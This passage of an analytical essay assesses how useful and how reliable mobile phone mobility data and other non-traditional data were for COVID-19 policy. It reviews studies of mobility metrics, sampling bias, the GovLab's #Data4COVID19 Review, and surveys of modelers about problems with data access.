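The Government of Canada's *Use and Privacy Protection of Public Heath Mobility Data* lists the agency's uses of the data, including studying possible links between movement and the spread of COVID-19. In *Evaluating the reliability of mobility metrics from aggregated mobile phone data* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021), Kishore, Taylor and colleagues tested how strong that link was in the United States. Buckee was one of the senior authors.

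The study covered 1,396 counties that had at least 100 confirmed cases by the end of June 2020. For each week from March to mid-June, it compared app location data with the estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The location measures included travel into and within a county and the number of places people visited. The study made this comparison separately for six types of county, from big cities to remote countryside.

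The model fitted much worse in the three more rural county types, so the main results come from the three more urban ones. In those, travel into a county had the strongest association with the reproduction number, with a coefficient of 0.757 (95% confidence interval 0.689 to 0.857). From week 15 of the year, in early April, the coefficient fell by 0.442, to about 0.315. The European Commission wrote to the mobile operators that same week.

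Kishore and colleagues offer several explanations. Masks and distancing made each meeting less risky, so the same amount of travel caused fewer infections. The reproduction number also changed little after early April, and the data may be too noisy to pick up small changes. In that case, phone data could detect a lockdown but not a slow rise in infections afterwards. The average number of places people visited also rose unexpectedly after restrictions began, probably because people took more walks and the software counted each five-minute stop as a new place.

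One author was chief technology officer of Camber Systems, which supplied the data. This conflict of interest is less worrying than Cuebiq's because the findings don't make the product look better. The study covers only one country and the first months of the pandemic, and an association can't show that travel caused the infections. But the study is a much better test than the case studies because it compares the data with something outside the partnership.

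Oliver and colleagues had argued in June 2020 that phone data could help governments see where people were going, understand the effects of restrictions, predict the spread of the virus and evaluate policies afterwards. Verhulst was a co-author, as were employees of the phone companies Orange and Telefónica. The results from Kishore and colleagues mainly weaken the argument about prediction. Phone data can still show a government whether people are staying home, even if the link to infections is weak. Oliver and colleagues acknowledged that face-to-face contact was hard to estimate from such data.

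They also argued that few governments used the data because of a shortage of skilled staff, reluctant companies, privacy concerns, researchers who pursued their own questions, and a lack of preparation. Kishore and colleagues' results suggest another reason, that officials may not have been able to learn very much about infections from the data after the first weeks.

Phone data also covers some people better than others. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared data from Facebook and Veraset with the 2020 census in all 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Facebook covered at least ten times as large a share of the population as Veraset. Its coverage was also more even, scoring 0.12 against Veraset's 0.28 on a scale where 0 means equal coverage everywhere. Veraset's users were concentrated in larger, richer and better-connected places, so a health agency using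 only Veraset data would have better information about those places than about smaller, poorer and more isolated ones. Canada's agency received some of its data from Veraset, though the bias there may have been different.

Phone company records aren't biased by people's choice of apps, and Vespe and colleagues thought these records probably represent the population better. They still leave out people without phones. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression* (2026) cites earlier research that found phone owners in Rwanda and Kenya were richer, better educated and more often male than the general population.

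Cabrera and colleagues found that local conditions, such as internet access and wealth, predict much of the bias in phone data, so statisticians could correct for some of it. They would need a reliable census for comparison, but many of the countries where phone data would be most useful don't have a recent one.

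## What later reviews, surveys and public deliberation found

In October 2022 The GovLab published *The #Data4COVID19 Review*, a broader study by Chafetz, Zahuranec and colleagues that covered mobility and three other subjects. It examined how governments had used non-traditional data, such as phone records, card payments and social media posts. Companies and others capture this data digitally, and it can be repurposed for public health. According to The Living Library, the work took eight months and had support from the Knight Foundation.

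The four subjects were health, mobility, economic activity and public sentiment, the largest categories of use in the repository. The team read the literature, interviewed people who had run projects, and consulted seven outside advisers, who also commented on the draft. The advisers who had helped build the field they were judging included Caroline Buckee of the COVID-19 Mobility Data Network, Leo Ferres of the Chilean institute in The GovLab's case studies, and Nuria Oliver, lead author of the 2020 article in favor of using phone data.

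The study included a use of data only if it had contributed to government decisions and had enough independent sources or possible interviewees. The team then favored uses that had recurred in several countries and gone beyond a pilot. These rules are sensible for a handbook, but they make it impossible to calculate a success rate from the selected cases. If 100 projects started and 10 influenced a decision, studying only those 10 would not reveal how often projects fail. Chafetz and colleagues write that in many cases they could not identify a specific impact, and that they did not intend to show cause and effect.

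They also applied the rules loosely. In their own table, they mark data from wearable devices as not having gone beyond pilots, yet they include wearables in the health chapter.

### Late and scattered projects

The Review's figures on timing come from the wider repository. Of 238 projects, 156 launched between March and May 2020, and 200 dealt with responding to the virus rather than preparing for a pandemic, recovering from one or reforming institutions afterwards. Only 13 percent had a local focus. Enthusiasm fell sharply after the first months, and many projects became inactive or stopped working. Advisers and interviewees blamed "pandemic fatigue". Companies' commitments lasted far longer than they had expected, and governments turned to other crises. The launch dates may exaggerate the fall, since The GovLab's search for projects probably slowed too.

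Some of the evidence on preparation is good. HealthMap picked up a news report of pneumonia-like cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019 because it was already running. Chafetz and colleagues contrast it with FluWatchers, a Canadian symptom survey that ran from October to May and began running year-round only in April 2020. FluWatchers is a weaker example, because the survey was in its normal season when the virus reached Canada.

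The advisers said that data holders competed to publish first, which produced many overlapping results that met no public need. Other projects failed to keep up with the disease. For example, COOPERA, a Japanese symptom app, did not add questions about loss of taste or smell.

In March 2020, King's College London and ZOE, a nutrition company, launched a British app that asked users about their symptoms. By April the researchers had identified loss of smell and taste as an early sign of COVID-19, and in May the United Kingdom added it to the official list of symptoms.

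In June 2021, a sewage sample from an area of Hong Kong with 33,000 residents gave the first evidence that the Delta variant was spreading in the city. The government took more samples within the area to find the buildings where it should require tests. Sewage testing detected the case three days earlier than clinical testing did. Wastewater contains no personal records, which makes privacy easier to protect, although the residents of those buildings still had to take a test.

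These two cases come closer than any of the mobility case studies to showing that data changed a decision. But both accounts come largely from the institutions that did the work, and a country might have added the symptom anyway as doctors reported more cases.

### The National COVID Cohort Collaborative

The Review's main health example is the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, or N3C, a database of American patient records. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the National Institutes of Health, set it up with partners in 2020. American hospitals record data in different ways, and research networks normally keep patients' records at each institution. This protects privacy but makes it hard to apply machine learning to records from the whole country.

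Hospitals and health plans send clinical and laboratory data, without patients' identities, to N3C's secure cloud platform, which combines the data and converts it to a common format (NCATS, 2024). Each institution first signs a transfer agreement. Researchers must say how they plan to use the data, and need approval from an ethics board if the records include dates or locations. The institutions don't have to ask patients for consent, because the records don't directly identify them.

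By 2022 N3C had over 300 participating institutions and about 14 billion rows of data. Researchers used the data to identify the patients most at risk and to study how the virus affected children. They also found that vaccines appeared to reduce the risk of long COVID. Chafetz and colleagues also credit N3C with helping to care for adults with weak immune systems, but don't explain how.

The team rated the project on 15 criteria. Seven concern planning, including cost, speed and whether the project had a well-defined problem to solve. The other eight concern governance and results, including whether anyone could act on the findings, whether the public saw the project as legitimate, and how it affected vulnerable groups. The ratings appear in charts without reasons for individual scores. The team calls the scores subjective and not based on calculations, so another team could reasonably have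 reached different ones. Much of the account relies on an interview with Melissa Haendel, N3C's co-lead.

The criteria themselves are more useful than the scores, because they cover the safeguards and results that the repository's template left out.

Volunteers did much of N3C's work, and in 2022 it was unclear what would happen when they lost interest. In June 2024, NCATS said hospitals were still contributing regularly, so N3C at least outlasted the emergency.

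### Why a huge survey got vaccination wrong

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with Facebook to survey the site's active users about COVID-19. About 250,000 Americans responded each week. Chafetz and colleagues discuss a paper by Valerie Bradley and co-authors, which reported that in May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points.

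A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct bias from some groups being more likely to answer. If half the population is vaccinated, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and one of 250,000 has a margin of about 0.2. But if vaccinated people are twice as likely to answer, two thirds of the answers will come from them, and the estimate will be 67 percent instead of 50. The estimate will be just as wrong with 250,000 answers as with 1,000, though it will look more precise.

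The same bias would exaggerate the trend. When 10 percent of people were vaccinated, this hypothetical survey would have shown 18 percent, so a real rise of 40 points would look like almost 50.

Statisticians can correct some of this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Delphi and Facebook did not weight by race or ethnicity. In their weighted data, the share of white adults was 8 percentage points too high, and the shares of Black and Asian people were about half what they should have been. Better weights would have helped only partly if vaccinated people within each group were also more willing to answer. Bradley and co-authors found that a much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 carefully recruited respondents, came close to the official figures.

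### What the public would accept

Chafetz and colleagues concluded that organizations often lacked a social license, meaning public acceptance that a use of data is legitimate, not just legal. Governments in a hurry relaxed existing protections. The United Kingdom suspended a duty of confidentiality that normally requires patients' consent, and the Netherlands stopped asking critically ill patients for consent. Organizations rarely had emergency rules developed with the public beforehand.

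This is stronger evidence that projects didn't consult the public than that the public didn't accept them. The Review describes criticism from privacy campaigners, but it also cites studies in which patients became more willing to share their health records during the pandemic. People trusted private companies less. A project could have had public support without consulting anyone, so finding out would require asking the public.

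The GovLab had already tried this in New York in 2020 with the Data Assembly, a set of online discussions about reusing data in a crisis, funded by the Henry Luce Foundation. It held separate sessions for data holders and policymakers, for civil rights and advocacy groups, and for residents. Participants broadly accepted reuse, with conditions. They wanted organizations to remain accountable when acting urgently, to put fairness to vulnerable communities first, and to work with local bodies that residents saw as legitimate. They also wanted more help for the public in understanding data.

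Deliberation gives people time to learn about a question and hear other views, so it is a good way to find out which conditions matter to them, but it can't show what share of New Yorkers would agree. The GovLab also chose the questions while already campaigning for more data reuse. Still, the conditions are demanding enough to be informative. TELUS and the Canadian government, for example, would have struggled to meet the accountability condition, since most customers probably did not know about their program.

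Chafetz and colleagues recommended holding more such discussions and giving the public a representative in negotiations over data contracts. Having a representative goes further than the citizen engagement step in the 2020 call, because the representative could object before the parties signed anything.

### Data challenges in poorer countries

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. In May 2020 COVIDaction, a program with British government funding, invited proposals for data tools to fight the pandemic in low- and middle-income countries and chose 12 to support. The application form asked about the biggest gaps in the use of COVID-19 data. Researchers connected with COVIDaction and The GovLab later sorted the answers in 50 of the 288 valid applications by theme.

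Of the 50 applicants, 44 (88 percent) described problems with data quality or access, 32 mentioned a lack of staff or institutional capacity, and 11 mentioned weak data protection. Eight described paper records and manual data entry as bottlenecks. A clinic that still recorded cases on paper had little usable data to share, so the partnerships that the 2020 call promoted would not have solved its problem.

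The 88 percent figure comes from people applying for money, who had a reason to emphasize gaps that their own tools could fill, as the researchers acknowledge. It doesn't measure how many datasets were poor or how many countries lacked good data.

The researchers also used the repository to find the organizers of 27 data challenges, but only seven answered their survey. Several said that next time they would ask for more detail in applications, define the problem more precisely and set clearer measures of success. Their answers support Zahuranec and Verhulst's complaint that too many projects started from the available data, though seven organizers is a very small sample.

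The last part of the study was a focus group with African professionals, including policymakers and entrepreneurs. The study invited them from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda through AfriLabs, a network of technology hubs. Participants said that mistrust of data sharing in Uganda left much useful data uncollected. In Nigeria, most people go first to a local public health center, but the government was not using these centers for COVID-19 tests. Participants also said that earlier research on malaria had helped identify Nigerian communities at high risk from COVID-19, an example of useful data that did not come from a technology company.

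### Getting data and getting results used

European modelers worked with more data but had their own difficulties obtaining it. *Nontraditional Data in Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Mazzoli, 2026) reports on a survey of 29 modelers and modeling teams and a workshop of about 50 experts in Brussels in March 2024.

The article distinguishes "first-mile" problems in getting data from "last-mile" problems in using the results. A modeler who wants phone data, for example, must first find out which company has it, negotiate access and get the files into a usable format. The last-mile problems come after the analysis, when officials have to understand the result, trust it and act on it. Solving every first-mile problem could still gain a government nothing if nobody read the modeler's report.

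About 66 percent of the datasets respondents used had at least one access problem. This figure probably understates the difficulty, because it leaves out datasets they never obtained. The survey also compared non-traditional data with traditional data such as test results and hospital admissions.

| | Traditional data | Non-traditional data |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available or obtainable through a government agreement | Over 83% | 55% |
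| Reluctance to share, as a share of reported access problems | 15% | 30% |
| Difficult for computers to read | 11% | 2% |

Traditional data was easier to obtain, but more of it came in formats that needed work. *Unconventional data, unprecedented insights* (Bolt, Gil-González and Oliver, 2024) helps explain this through interviews in Spain and Italy with 18 people, 14 of them researchers. Interviewees said that access to non-traditional data was hard to arrange, but that the data was often more reliable than health data once it began to arrive. Overwhelmed health agencies released their figures late, and researchers then had to clean them.

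Only 10 percent of the modelers in the survey, about three people, could use all the data they needed. The sample was small, and Mazzoli warns against generalizing from the results because the survey went to modeling networks whose members were already interested in non-traditional data.

Seventy-nine percent of respondents said that they had used data to inform public health policy. "Inform" could mean anything from sending a minister a chart to persuading a government to close schools, so the figure is only weak evidence that getting data used in policy was easier than obtaining it. The officials who received the analyses might also have answered differently.

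The workshop's ten proposals included data stewards, data collaboratives and long-term funding, much like the 2020 call. Two of the authors, Verhulst and Ciro Cattuto, had helped start that call, and Cattuto had also advised the 2022 Review. Staff from Meta, Orange and Mastercard attended the workshop. The organizers drew the proposals from their own notes, without a formal method of analysis. Agreement between the call and the workshop is therefore weak evidence that the proposals would work. Bolt and colleagues' study is not fully independent either, because Oliver advised the Review and Bolt attended the workshop.

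The article's examples of what has happened since the pandemic are more informative. Most companies' data-sharing programs have ended, which supports the call's warning about short-lived partnerships. One exception is Spain's transport ministry, which has worked with Orange and the data company Nommon to regularly publish detailed tables of trips since early 2020. European statistical offices are also developing a common method for processing mobile operators' data, which was Vespe and colleagues' top priority for the next pandemic.

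The studies agree that access was poor and that organizations improvised most partnerships after the virus had arrived. They differ more on how useful the data was. Bolt and colleagues' interviewees thought public health agencies had missed opportunities to use it. Chafetz and colleagues were more cautious, writing that organizations had no evidence base for predicting which kinds of project would work best. If so, some officials may have had good reason to ignore the data.
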